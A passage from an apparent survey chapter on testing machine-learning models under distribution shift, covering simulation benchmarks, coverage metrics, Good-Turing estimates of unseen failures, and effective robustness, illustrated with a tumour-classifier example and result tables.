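If no recorded example has the desired shift, an evaluator can make one. Rendered street scenes such as SYNTHIA and StreetHazards let researchers change the season, weather, time of day or style of architecture. Staging photographs is less artificial. For ObjectNet, people photographed household objects with prescribed rotations, backgrounds and viewpoints. This gives real images with a known shift, but the poses are somewhat unnatural.

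In engineering, the model may have to imitate the simulator itself. In *SIMSHIFT*, Setinek, Galletti and colleagues (2026) study networks that replace slow physical simulations of hot steel rolling, sheet-metal forming, electric motors and heatsinks. A few input numbers, such as a sheet's thickness, completely determine each simulation's outcome. Specialists named the most influential number for each type of simulation, and the researchers used one range of its values for training and a separate range for testing. They then trained networks on the full range and found that the networks' internal representations clustered along the same numbers, which supports the specialists' choice.

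Each task has an easy, a medium and a hard shift. To check these labels, Setinek and colleagues measured how well a classifier could tell simulation results in the training range from those in the test range. The measure, called the proxy A-distance, is

$$2(1-2\epsilon),$$

where $\epsilon$ is the classifier's error rate. It is 0 if the classifier can only guess and 2 if it is always right.

| Shift | Electric motor | Sheet-metal forming | Heatsink | Steel rolling |
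|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.211 | 0.622 | 0.765 | 1.470 |
| Medium | 0.314 | 0.929 | 1.767 | 1.765 |
| Hard | 0.421 | 1.123 | 1.995 | 1.787 |

The distance increases with the difficulty label within every task, but the same label can cover shifts of very different sizes in different tasks. The hard shift for motors is smaller than the easy shift for any other task. At the motor shift's distance of 0.421, the classifier is wrong about 39 per cent of the time, while for the hard heatsink shift it is almost never wrong. Averaging the four "hard" scores would therefore mix mild shifts with extreme ones.

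SIMSHIFT offers more control than any of the other suites, because its builders can choose the size of the shift and the simulator supplies the correct answer. Its problems are simple in one respect, since they cover only steady states and not processes that develop over time. A good score means that the network's predictions match the simulator's under new settings, so if the simulator leaves out wear on the rollers, the test does too. The correct answers can also take a lot of computing resources. The heatsink data contain only 512 simulations, but these average over four million points each and take up 520 gigabytes in total.

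Image generators need no physical model of the scene, and they have become cheap. Yang and colleagues paid about eight cents a picture, or $310 for all 3,880. Checking the pictures takes more effort than generating them. People had to confirm that each picture matched its description and that the stated answer was still correct, and they sometimes rewrote the description. Test questions written or rephrased by language models need similar checks, since a change of wording can also change the right answer.

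Generated pictures may also be too easy. OpenAI's o3 model scored 50.0 per cent on them but 29.0 per cent on the original photographs with the same misleading features. Yang and colleagues attribute such gaps to the simpler scenes, but they may also arise because the original questions were ones that a related model had failed. The chest X-ray study from the previous section is more encouraging, because simulated and real changes affected scores in nearly the same way. But its researchers could compare the two only because they already had real data with the shift.

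### Realism, control, cost and reach

The five procedures involve different compromises:

| Procedure | Realism | Control | Main cost | Out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmed corruptions | Real inputs with artificial changes | High, and the old labels still apply | Little beyond computing | Changes that nobody can program, such as a new kind of patient |
| Collection from practice | High | Low, because several things change at once | Labelling, specialists, permission to use the data | Sources that nobody may share, and shifts that fail the entry criteria |
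| Re-splitting | Real inputs, sometimes in unlikely divisions | Moderate, because correlated factors change too | Low if the dataset already describes its examples | Anything absent from the dataset |
| Search for failures | Usually real inputs, but in unrepresentative proportions | Low unless a further test isolates the cause | A large pool and human checking | Failures that the searching model or person does not encounter |
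| Simulation and generation | As good as the simulator or generator | High for simulators, lower for generators | From cents per picture to long simulations | Effects missing from the simulator or the instructions |

Any of these methods could easily miss the ink problem. A programmer could draw circles on slides, and an image generator could paint them, but only if somebody had already thought of ink. Re-splitting the company's own slides could expose the problem by accident if they included both marked and unmarked slides and the held-out ones happened to be unmarked. A search for failures could find tumours that the classifier missed because nobody had circled them, but only if the pool contained such slides and a pathologist had labelled them.

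Collecting slides from new hospitals is the most promising option, since the slides would include each hospital's pen marks even if nobody had thought to test for them. But if the classifier scored lower at one hospital, the company couldn't tell whether ink was responsible, because the scanner, the stain and the patients would differ too. To find out, it could digitally erase the pen circles and run the classifier again.

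## Measuring how much of the space a suite covers

Suppose the company has six test sets for its tumour classifier, one for each combination of two scanners and three stain strengths. All the slides come from older patients and have no ink on them. The suite covers all six combinations of scanner and stain. If patients' age is added as a third axis with two levels, there are 12 combinations and the suite covers half of them. If ink is added as a fourth axis, present or absent, there are 24 and the suite covers a quarter.

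A suite's coverage is the share of all possible combinations of values on a stated list of axes that the suite contains. The same slides have a coverage of 100, 50 or 25 per cent depending on which axes are listed. Each added two-level factor that stays constant across the suite halves the figure, so ten more would reduce 25 per cent to about 0.02 per cent. Coverage of "all possible shifts" can't be calculated, because these include factors nobody has listed and there is no total number of combinations to divide by.

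Even a coarse list of shift types can expose a gap in coverage. *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 26 papers on methods for selecting test inputs. Eleven of the papers used adversarial inputs, which are altered to cause mistakes, and eight used corrupted ones. Only two used natural shifts, and none used label shift.

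### Covering every pair of conditions

Software testers rarely have time to try every combination of settings. They often settle for every pair, because in ordinary software the interactions among a few components cause nearly all failures. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, apply this idea to the data for a learned model. Let $\mathcal U^t$ be the set of valid combinations of $t$ factor levels, and $D^t$ the ones that appear in a dataset $D$. The $t$-way coverage is

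$$CC^t(D)=\frac{|D^t|}{|\mathcal U^t|}.$$

With four two-level factors, the tumour classifier has 16 full combinations. There are six ways to choose two factors and four combinations of levels for each choice, which makes 24 pairs. Five test sets are enough to include them all:

| Test set | Scanner | Stain | Patients | Ink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Normal | Older | None |
| 2 | A | Pale | Younger | Circled |
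| 3 | B | Normal | Younger | Circled |
| 4 | B | Pale | Older | Circled |
| 5 | B | Pale | Younger | None |

The company could also start from ordinary conditions and change one factor at a time. That takes five test sets too, but they include only 18 of the 24 pairs, because no two changes occur together. ImageNet-C has this design and includes 1,155 of the 3,780 possible pairs of levels, or 31 per cent.

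Covering every pair still leaves out many larger combinations. The five test sets in the table include 20 of the 32 possible triples and five of the 16 full combinations. The coverage figure also depends on how the evaluator divides each factor, because a continuous factor such as stain strength must first be split into levels, as *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics* (2023) notes. And a pair counts as covered even if it appears only once. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) uses a finer measure, the KL divergence between the frequencies of adjacent operation pairs in the test and training data.

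Cody and colleagues compare two datasets by computing the share of pairs of factor values in one that are missing from the other. They trained a network on upright handwritten digits and tested it on rotated ones. The four factors were the digit itself, whether it contains a closed loop, how much ink it uses, and its position on a map of the images produced by a second network.

| Rotation | Accuracy | Upright pairs missing from rotated images | Rotated pairs missing from upright images | Accuracy, all pairs familiar | Accuracy, at least one new pair |
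|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 95% | 4% | 7% | 96% | 81% |
| 45° | 44% | 9% | 10% | 49% | 18% |
| 90° | 17% | 28% | 9% | 21% | 9% |

At every angle, accuracy was lower on images with an unfamiliar pair, so the measure can pick out difficult cases. But accuracy on images whose pairs were all familiar still fell to 21 per cent. The share of new pairs in the rotated images, which is the natural measure of novelty, hardly changed as accuracy collapsed, while the share of familiar pairs missing from those images rose steadily. Coverage tracked the failure because the fourth factor responds to rotation. In early experiments without that factor, coverage had no correlation with error, because the loop and the amount of ink barely change when a digit turns.

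Cody and colleagues say the result refutes critics who had argued that coverage is unrelated to errors on natural inputs. But seven angles of a single shift are weak evidence against those critics, because any measure that increases with the angle would correlate with error.

### Diversity shift and correlation shift

Some measures need no list of factors because they estimate from the data what differs between a training set and a test set. Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, consider features $z$ that do not determine the right answer, such as the scanner or a pen mark. Let $p$ be the training distribution and $q$ the test distribution. Some values of $z$ occur in only one of the two (the set $\mathcal S$), and the rest occur in both (the set $\mathcal T$). Diversity shift measures the novelty in $\mathcal S$:

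$$D_{div}=\frac12\int_{\mathcal S}|p(z)-q(z)|\,dz.$$

Correlation shift measures how much the link between feature and answer changes in $\mathcal T$:

$$D_{cor}=\frac12\int_{\mathcal T}\sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\sum_{y}|p(y\mid z)-q(y\mid z)|\,dz.$$

Suppose 60 per cent of the training slides come from scanner A and 40 per cent from scanner B, while the new hospital uses A and C equally. B appears only in training and C only at the new hospital, so the diversity shift is $\tfrac12(0.4+0.5)=0.45$. Now suppose half the slides in training and half at the new hospital have an ink circle. In training, 90 per cent of circled slides and 10 per cent of the others contain tumour, but at the new hospital 50 per cent of each group do. The probability of tumour changes by 0.4 in both groups, so the correlation shift is 0.4.

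To estimate the two quantities, Ye and colleagues train a network to guess which environment an example came from, and treat the network's internal features as $z$. They need examples from the test environment to do this, so the method describes shifts that a suite already contains. Most of the datasets they measured lie close to one axis or the other:

| Dataset | What changes | Diversity shift | Correlation shift |
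|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | Hospital | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| Terra Incognita | Site of the wildlife camera | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| PACS | Style of picture | 0.82 | 0.00 |
| ColoredMNIST | Link between colour and answer | 0.00 | 0.62 |
| NICO | Link between background and answer | 0.00 | 0.53 |

A suite made of the top three would show no correlation shift, partly because of how the two measures are defined. Since $\sqrt{pq}$ is never more than the average of $p$ and $q$, the two measures can't add up to more than 1. With a diversity shift of 0.98, Camelyon17 could have a correlation shift of at most 0.02, whatever its slides looked like. If a new scanner makes every slide recognisably different, correlation shift won't register a change in what ink on a slide indicates, even though that change could still mislead the classifier.

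Ye and colleagues then compared ordinary training with 15 methods designed for OOD generalisation, on four datasets dominated by diversity shift and three dominated by correlation shift. A method gained a point for each dataset where its accuracy was above the error bar for ordinary training, and lost a point for each where it was below. Three methods had a positive total on the diversity-shift datasets and a negative total on the correlation-shift datasets. Two had the reverse, and none had a positive total on both.

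The scoring exaggerates the contrast. MMD, one of the three methods, scored +2 on diversity shift and −1 on correlation shift. Yet its average accuracy was lower than that of ordinary training on the diversity datasets (69.7 per cent against 70.5) and higher on the correlation datasets (68.5 against 63.1). The two measures disagree because the scoring counts a gain of 0.2 points on PACS as much as a loss of 4.3 points on the wildlife photographs, so it is hard to say which methods suit which shift. But no method beat ordinary training on both groups of datasets by either measure, so a developer who tested a method on one group had little reason to expect a gain on the other.

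### Covariate and concept shift in NICO++

*NICO++* (Zhang, He and colleagues) proposes measures for the two shifts defined in the first section, changes in $P(X)$ and in $P(Y\mid X)$. Its measure of covariate shift, $M_{cov}$, is the most that any two classifiers' rate of disagreement changes between training and test inputs. When the loss counts errors, $M_{cov}$ is half the quantity $d_H$ from the theorems of Ben-David and colleagues. If the classifiers can be any functions, it equals half the total difference between the two input distributions, and runs from 0 when they are identical to 1 when they don't overlap.

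Concept shift compares the correct labelling rules of the two domains, $f_{tr}$ and $f_{te}$. If the fourth hospital's guideline changes the answer for borderline lesions, which make up 8 per cent of the training slides and 15 per cent of the new ones, the rules disagree on 8 per cent of one set and 15 per cent of the other. The smaller figure is $M^{min}_{cpt}$ and the larger is $M^{max}_{cpt}$. For a model with training error $\varepsilon_{tr}$, the test error then lies within

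$$M^{max}_{cpt}-M_{cov}-\varepsilon_{tr}\;\le\;\varepsilon_{te}\;\le\;\varepsilon_{tr}+M_{cov}+M^{min}_{cpt}.$$

With a training error of 5 per cent and a covariate shift of 0.10, the tumour classifier's error at the fourth hospital would be between 0 and 23 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues argue that a benchmark should have a large covariate shift, which makes it challenging, and a small concept shift, which keeps it solvable. Their own dataset has more than 230,000 photographs of 80 kinds of object, each in ten shared settings such as grass, water and dim light, and it does best on both counts:

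| Dataset | Covariate shift | Concept shift (smaller) | Concept shift (larger) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NICO++ | 0.338 | 0.152 | 0.192 |
| PACS | 0.325 | 0.434 | 0.537 |
| DomainNet | 0.302 | 0.247 | 0.612 |
| VLCS | 0.256 | 0.303 | 0.523 |
| Office-Home | 0.238 | 0.353 | 0.505 |
| MNIST-M | 0.225 | 0.243 | 0.449 |

The concept shift figures are hard to take literally. PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and a sketch of a dog has the same correct label as a photograph of one, so the true concept shift should be close to zero. The estimate is around 0.5 because the true labelling rules are unknown, so Zhang and colleagues use models trained on each domain instead. A model trained on photographs often misclassifies sketches, and the measure counts those errors as differences in labelling. A low score therefore partly means that models already transfer well between the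 domains. Choosing benchmarks with low scores would favour solvable shifts, much as the entry criteria for WILDS do.

Figures from different studies can't be compared directly either. By definition, covariate shift with unrestricted classifiers is at least as large as diversity shift, yet the estimates for PACS are 0.33 for covariate shift and 0.82 for diversity shift. The estimates evidently depend heavily on the networks used to make them.

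### Strengths that nobody tested

A suite may contain the right kind of shift but not the strength at which a model fails. Li, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, added noise to handwritten digits at ten levels. They trained networks on clean digits and the lowest level, using ordinary training and more than 20 specialised methods. For each method, they took the three models out of 20 that did best at level 4 and tested them on stronger noise:

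| Training method and network | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, small network | 77.8% | 47.7% | 26.5% |
| Mixup, small network | 93.2% | 84.1% | 69.2% |
| Ordinary, ResNet-50 | 97.4% | 84.0% | 54.8% |
| Spectral decoupling, ResNet-50 | 97.8% | 92.4% | 76.5% |
| VREx, ResNet-50 | 64.6% | 32.1% | 17.4% |

Some decline is unsurprising, since noise destroys information and the researchers had picked the winners at level 4. It is more worrying that ordinary training and spectral decoupling are within half a point of each other at level 4 but about 22 points apart at level 6, because a suite that stopped at level 4 would have shown almost no difference between them.

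Testing only the strongest shift can miss failures on milder ones. Li and colleagues also trained networks on clean data together with strongly shifted data. The networks that coped with strong noise also coped with mild noise. But adding the largest rotations to the training data could make a network worse at small angles than training on upright digits alone, and adding the darkest simulated low-light photographs lowered accuracy even on clean images.

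Large-scale pre-training did not remove the problem. A simple digit classifier using features from CLIP, which OpenAI trained on images and captions and released in 2021, was as good on clean digits as a network trained from scratch. At the lowest noise level it fell more than 40 points behind in one comparison, possibly because such noise is rare in CLIP's training images. These are small tasks and CLIP is an old model, so the results are weak evidence about current systems. They are still a reason to report accuracy at each strength, whereas ImageNet-C's usual score averages over five. *MetaShift* (2022) allows something similar for natural images by providing 12,868 sets of photographs and a distance score between any two sets.

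### Several shifts at once

The pairs missing from a one-at-a-time suite are the cases in which two things change together. Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, tested such cases on a large scale. They took five datasets whose images have labelled attributes, and chose training images so as to create three kinds of shift:

- *Spurious correlation*: for example, nearly all squares are red and nearly all hearts are blue in training.
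- *Low data drift*: some values of an attribute are rare in training.
- *Unseen data shift*: some values are absent from training.

In the test data, every combination of attributes was equally common. Three attributes per dataset gave nine settings with a single shift and 24 with two or three different shifts on different attributes. Across five datasets, these settings gave 165 pairs of training and test data, and three real-world datasets brought the total to 168. The researchers trained more than 100,000 models to evaluate 26 algorithms.

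Combined shifts were harder on average than single ones, but their effects were not additive. Spurious correlation alone was harder than the other two shifts together, and adding either of them to it made almost no difference. This could be a floor effect. On a dataset with three shapes, a model that judges shape only by colour is right a third of the time when colours are evenly mixed, the same as guessing, so another shift can hardly lower its accuracy further. In any case, a developer who knows how much each shift lowers accuracy on its own can't calculate the effect of a combination without knowing which shifts are involved.

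Jeon and colleagues also found that methods which helped with one shift tended to help with the others, which conflicts with the result from *OoD-Bench*. The disagreement may arise because the best methods overall were simple forms of data augmentation, which train a model on randomly altered copies of its training inputs. These methods raised accuracy even when there was no shift, so they may have helped across shifts partly because they produced better classifiers in general.

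### Tests that resemble the training data

Augmentation also makes coverage harder to measure, because it can unintentionally bring the training data close to the test data. Researchers normally keep the test corruptions out of training, as Hendrycks and Dietterich advise. But *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, 2021) gives motion blur as an example of how similar images can still get in. Overlaying slightly shifted copies of an image produces something that looks like blur, and in the paper's experiment this augmentation greatly improved accuracy on blurred images, while changing the colours did not help.

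They measured the resemblance with a network's internal features. Let $f(t)$ be the average change in those features when a transformation $t$ is applied to a sample of images. The distance between an augmentation scheme and a corruption is then

$$d_{MSD}=\min_{a}\big\|f(a)-\mathbb E_c[f(c)]\big\|,$$

where $a$ ranges over a large sample of augmentations and the expectation is over random versions of the corruption. The minimum matters because a network needs only a few similar examples in training to cope with a corruption. Across 512 augmentation schemes, a smaller distance went with a lower error, with a rank correlation above 0.6 for 12 of 15 corruptions.

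Mintun and colleagues then built a replacement for ImageNet-C, called ImageNet-C-bar. They wrote 30 new corruptions, including ripples, sparkles and checkerboards, and kept ten that lay far from the original 15. They also matched the difficulty, so that a network with only standard augmentation made about as many errors on both benchmarks.

| Augmentation | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on ImageNet-C-bar | Gain over standard, old set | Gain over standard, new set |
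|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard only | 58.1% | 57.7% | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches, looks as good as AugMix on the original benchmark but loses most of its advantage on the new one. Five models that do not depend mainly on augmentation show no consistent decline, which suggests that the new corruptions aren't simply harder.

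The new set was chosen for its distance from the old one, so these errors don't estimate how the models would do on corruptions in ordinary use. The distance measure is imperfect, because it placed one of the new noises far from an old noise that is conceptually similar. Every augmentation helped with that new noise. When it and the checkerboard are excluded, the errors are 57.3 per cent for AutoAugment, 57.2 per cent for Patch Gaussian and 57.4 per cent for standard augmentation.

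The broader schemes kept about half of their gains, so the models had learned something beyond the benchmark. But a suite's 15 corruptions provide less evidence about unfamiliar conditions if the training data already contained corruptions similar to several of them. This is still a concern, since *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) describes augmentation as a dominant approach to corruption robustness. Mintun and colleagues recommend holding out a separate set of dissimilar corruptions for the final test, just as developers hold out test images.

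### Estimating failures that nobody has seen

Ecologists have a similar problem when they want to know how much of a forest's wildlife they have missed. The statistician I. J. Good published a solution in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing. If an ecologist observes $n$ animals and $f_1$ species appear exactly once, the estimated chance that the next animal belongs to a new species is

$$\frac{f_1}{n}.$$

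A species that makes up a share $p_i$ of the animals goes unseen in $n$ draws with probability $(1-p_i)^n$, so the expected share of animals that belong to unseen species is $\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^n$. It appears exactly once with probability $n\,p_i(1-p_i)^{n-1}$, so the expected value of $f_1/n$ is $\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{n-1}$. This is slightly larger, so the estimate is slightly too high on average.

The company could treat types of failure as species. Suppose it checks 2,000 randomly drawn slides and finds 100 wrong diagnoses. Pathologists attribute 60 to ink, 25 to folded tissue and nine to air bubbles, and the other six each have a cause that occurs only once. From those six, the company can estimate that 6 per cent of future errors, or 0.3 per cent of all slides, will involve a cause it has not yet seen. This is the closest thing to a coverage figure for unlisted factors, because nobody has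 to list the causes beforehand. It does not show how many unknown causes there are, what they are or how much harm they do.

The method assumes that the observations are independent draws from the population in which people will use the system, and that the developer counts repeated encounters. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability*, apply it to software testers' reports and point out that public bug archives fail the second condition, because they list most defects only once, however many users encounter them. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes applying the method to automatically generated inputs, where the result is the chance that the generator's next input exposes an error, which may be very different from the chance that a user encounters one.

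Published test suites also fail the condition, because someone chose the shifts. ImageNet-C shows how badly the estimate can go wrong. The estimated chance of a new species is 100 per cent if each of its 15 corruptions counts as a species, since each appears only once. The estimate falls to zero if the species are its four families (noise, blur, weather and digital changes), since each appears at least three times.

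Even with proper sampling, the result depends on how finely the evaluator divides the types. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) applies the idea to estimate how much of a system's use falls in states with too few examples. For recordings from wearable sensors, the paper first defines states by 14 activities, then adds the sensor's tilt (44 states) and the intensity of movement (78 states). The estimated blind spot grew with each addition, although the data stayed the same. With still finer states, about 95 per cent of one set of recordings fell in states with fewer than five examples, as did 95 per cent of 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis code. Pal and colleagues present the agreement as a sign of a general phenomenon, but they chose how finely to divide the recordings. They also calculated both figures from observed frequencies, which give zero probability to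 any state absent from the data, so the 95 per cent consists entirely of states that were observed, but rarely.

Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas show that $f_1/n$ is an upper bound only on average. In their simulation with 20 equally common defects and 25 observations, the estimate averaged 29.3 per cent and the true figure 27.7 per cent, but the estimate was at least as high as the true figure in only 53 per cent of samples. A developer who needs a reliable bound has to add a margin for sampling error. Predicting what a new sample much larger than the first would turn up is riskier still, because the standard formula can then give impossible answers, according to *Rediscovery of Good-Turing estimators via Bayesian nonparametrics* (2014).

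For the tumour classifier, independence is the hardest condition to meet. If the 2,000 slides all come from the three training hospitals, the 0.3 per cent figure applies only to further slides from those hospitals, and pen marks at a fourth hospital could still cause errors on 20 per cent of its slides. To estimate the chance of a new problem at the next hospital, the company would have to draw hospitals at random, record which types of failure occur at each, and count the types that occur at only one hospital.

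## Whether robustness is one trait or many

Few companies can test a model on a random sample of hospitals. Most test it on a handful of shifts and hope that the results carry over to the rest, which is reasonable only if models that perform well under one shift also tend to perform well under others. Researchers have checked this by comparing many models' scores on several test sets. Some results suggest that robustness is a single trait, hardly different from ordinary accuracy, while others suggest that it is several traits with little connection between them.

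### A second ImageNet test set

By 2019, researchers had been competing on the same ImageNet test photographs for almost ten years, and many suspected that the best models worked well only on those photographs. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues tested this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) by building a second test set, ImageNetV2. They collected 10,000 photographs from Flickr, one of the original sources, uploaded around the same time as the originals, and paid workers to check the labels under the original instructions.

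Accuracy fell by about 11 to 14 percentage points, far more than the one point that chance could explain. The order of the models hardly changed:

| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet-A | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |
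| Fisher vectors (no deep network) | 35.1% | 24.1% | 65 | 65 |

The newest models lost slightly less accuracy on the new photographs than older networks such as AlexNet. If researchers had overfitted to the old photographs, the newest models should have lost the most, because they came after the most rounds of tuning. Recht and colleagues think the new photographs were a little harder. When they kept only the easiest candidate photographs, the models recovered almost all of their original accuracy.

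They summarised the scores with a straight line, in which new accuracy is 1.11 times the original accuracy minus 20.2 points. The line works well near the top of the table, but it predicts 18.8 per cent for Fisher vectors, which scored 24.1. Accuracy has to stay between 0 and 100 per cent, so a straight line can't fit the whole range well. Later studies stretch both axes first. The probit transform, $\Phi^{-1}$, replaces each accuracy with a position on the bell curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0, 84 per cent becomes about 1 and 97.7 per cent becomes about 2. On this scale, the line through PNASNet and AlexNet is

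$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{new})=0.941\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{old})-0.305.$$

It predicts 66.7 per cent for ResNet-152, 62.0 for VGG-19 and 25.3 for Fisher vectors. Two models are enough to predict the other three to within about a percentage point.

### Effective robustness

A model can therefore do well on a shifted test set just because it is accurate on ordinary images. To separate the two, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, fit a line to models trained in the standard way and measure how far any other model lies above it. If $\beta(x)$ is the shifted accuracy that the line predicts for a model with ordinary accuracy $x$, the effective robustness of a model $f$ is

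$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)\big),$$

where $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is accuracy on the ordinary test set and $\mathrm{acc}_2$ is accuracy on the shifted one.

Suppose a team retrains ResNet-152 with a new method. Its ordinary accuracy falls from 78.3 to 76.0 per cent, and its accuracy on ImageNetV2 rises from 67.0 to 68.0 per cent. The line above predicts 64.0 per cent on ImageNetV2 for a model with 76.0 per cent ordinary accuracy, so the retrained model's effective robustness is four points. The gain under the shift, which Taori and colleagues call relative robustness, is only one point.

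A change can raise a model's effective robustness while making the model worse. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, point out that mixing a model's answers with random guesses lifts it above the line. If guesses replace half of ResNet-152's answers, its accuracy drops to 39.2 per cent on the original photographs and 33.6 per cent on the new ones. The line predicts 28.7 per cent on the new photographs, so the degraded model has an effective robustness of nearly five points, but its relative robustness is minus 33 points.

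Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models. Most methods designed to improve robustness left models about as accurate on ImageNetV2 as their ImageNet accuracy predicted. The main exceptions among accurate models were trained on far more data, but the three largest gains reported were only 2.1, 1.5 and 1.1 percentage points above the predicted accuracy. Another network, trained on 300 times the usual amount of data, scored 0.23 points below its predicted accuracy.

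These results support the idea of a single trait, but the trait is accuracy on ordinary images. To see whether anything else carries over between shifts, Taori and colleagues compared effective robustness on different test sets. Effective robustness to artificial corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, accounting for about 6 per cent of the variation. For adversarial attacks, the correlation was −0.05. However, the models differed so little in effective robustness on ImageNetV2 that these weak correlations are only mild evidence of separate traits.

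### Accuracy on the line

Miller and colleagues looked for similar lines elsewhere, using more than 3,000 trained models. In the table, $R^2$ is the share of the variation in shifted scores that the line explains on the probit scale. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten classes.

| Training data | Shift | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Rebuilt test set (CIFAR-10.2) | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | Rebuilt test set (ImageNetV2) | 0.996 |
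| CIFAR-10 | Artificial fog | 0.990 |
| Satellite images | Later years, scored on the worst region | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs | New cameras, models pre-trained on ImageNet | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs | New cameras, models trained from scratch | 0.536 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary Gaussian noise | 0.44 |

On CIFAR-10.2, nearest-neighbour methods and random forests fell on the same line as neural networks. Changing a network's size, stopping its training early or giving it less data only moved it along that line.

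The doctoral dissertation *Validity Challenges in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Miller, 2022) includes these experiments and adds a study of a reading-comprehension benchmark, in which models answer questions about Wikipedia articles. When the questions were about other kinds of text, all models scored lower, but their ranking often stayed the same. The dissertation's introduction mentions more than 100,000 models and 60 shifts, but the chapter on the experiments gives 100,000 as the number of test-set evaluations. Many of these evaluations tested the same model at different points in training, so the number of separately trained models is far smaller.

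Why should so many different models lie on one line? Miller and colleagues offer a simple case. Inputs are lists of $d$ numbers, and the two possible answers correspond to two round Gaussian clouds with centres at $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. A linear classifier looks only at an input's position along one direction $\theta$, of length 1, and its accuracy is $\Phi(\theta\cdot\mu/\sigma)$. The shift multiplies $\mu$ by $\alpha$ and the spread by $\gamma$, and then adds to $\mu$ a step of length $\beta$ in a random direction $\Delta$. The new accuracy satisfies

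$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{new})=\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{old})+\frac{\beta\,(\theta\cdot\Delta)}{\gamma\sigma}.$$

The first term is the same straight line for every classifier. The second term depends on the classifier's direction, but in high dimensions a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given $\theta$, so the term shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt d$. With $\alpha=0.7$ and $\gamma=1$, a classifier with 95 per cent accuracy drops to about 87.5 per cent, and one with 99 per cent accuracy drops to about 94.8 per cent, whatever features they use.

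The argument applies only if the shift's direction is unrelated to the models. An attacker breaks this condition by choosing the direction on purpose. A hospital that stops circling tumours in ink can also break it, because the change affects exactly the feature that an ink-reliant classifier measures. The clouds must also keep their shape. Gaussian noise on photographs breaks this second condition because it is equally strong in all directions, while photographs vary much more in some directions than in others. When Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same pattern of variation as the photographs, $R^2$ rose from 0.44 to 0.93.

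One of the clearest exceptions is Camelyon17, the tumour dataset from WILDS. Among models with about 95 per cent accuracy on slides from familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50 per cent, which is chance level, to 95 per cent. Neither averaging each model over ten training runs nor pre-training on ImageNet removed the spread, but strong data augmentation reduced it. Slides from the same hospital resemble each other, so the test set may behave like a much smaller one.

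### Methods that help on some shifts only

A training method that improves robustness in general should help on any shift. Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, tested several methods on new datasets. One, ImageNet-R, contains 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of ImageNet objects. With another, they tested whether networks trained to recognise types of business from photographs of shopfronts in the United States, Canada and Mexico could do the same in France.

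| Training | Error, ordinary photographs | Error, renditions | Error, familiar shopfronts | Error, French shopfronts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | 7.9% | 63.9% | 27.2% | 56.7% |
| With speckle noise | 8.1% | 62.1% | 28.5% | 57.4% |
| With artistic styles | 8.9% | 58.5% | 29.9% | 59.3% |
| With AugMix | 7.1% | 58.9% | 26.6% | 55.4% |
| With DeepAugment | 7.5% | 57.8% | 30.5% | 59.1% |

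All four augmentations reduced errors on renditions. DeepAugment, which distorts training images by passing them through a deliberately damaged network, was the best of the four on renditions but the second worst on French shopfronts. Only AugMix, which combines simple image operations, reduced errors on French shopfronts, and by just 1.3 points. This is probably because augmentation changes textures, as renditions do, whereas French shopfronts differ in architecture and design.

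Pre-training on a larger labelled collection helped with artificial corruptions and real blurry photographs, but hardly at all with renditions. Larger networks helped with all three. On a set of clothing photographs with changed zoom, viewpoint and visibility, no method did much better than its accuracy on unshifted photographs would predict.

These findings are compatible with those of Taori and colleagues, although Hendrycks and colleagues present them as a refutation. They point out that augmentation with artificial distortions improved accuracy on real renditions, and that every method that helped on ImageNet-C also helped on 1,000 real blurry photographs. But ImageNetV2 contains ordinary photographs, so there is little reason to expect training on distorted textures to help with it. In a later version of their paper, Taori and colleagues also analysed ImageNet-R and found that DeepAugment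 combined with AugMix had an effective robustness of 11.2 points on it. Artificial corruptions can stand in for real shifts that alter the same features, such as real blur, but that is no reason to trust them for a geographic shift, such as a move to France.

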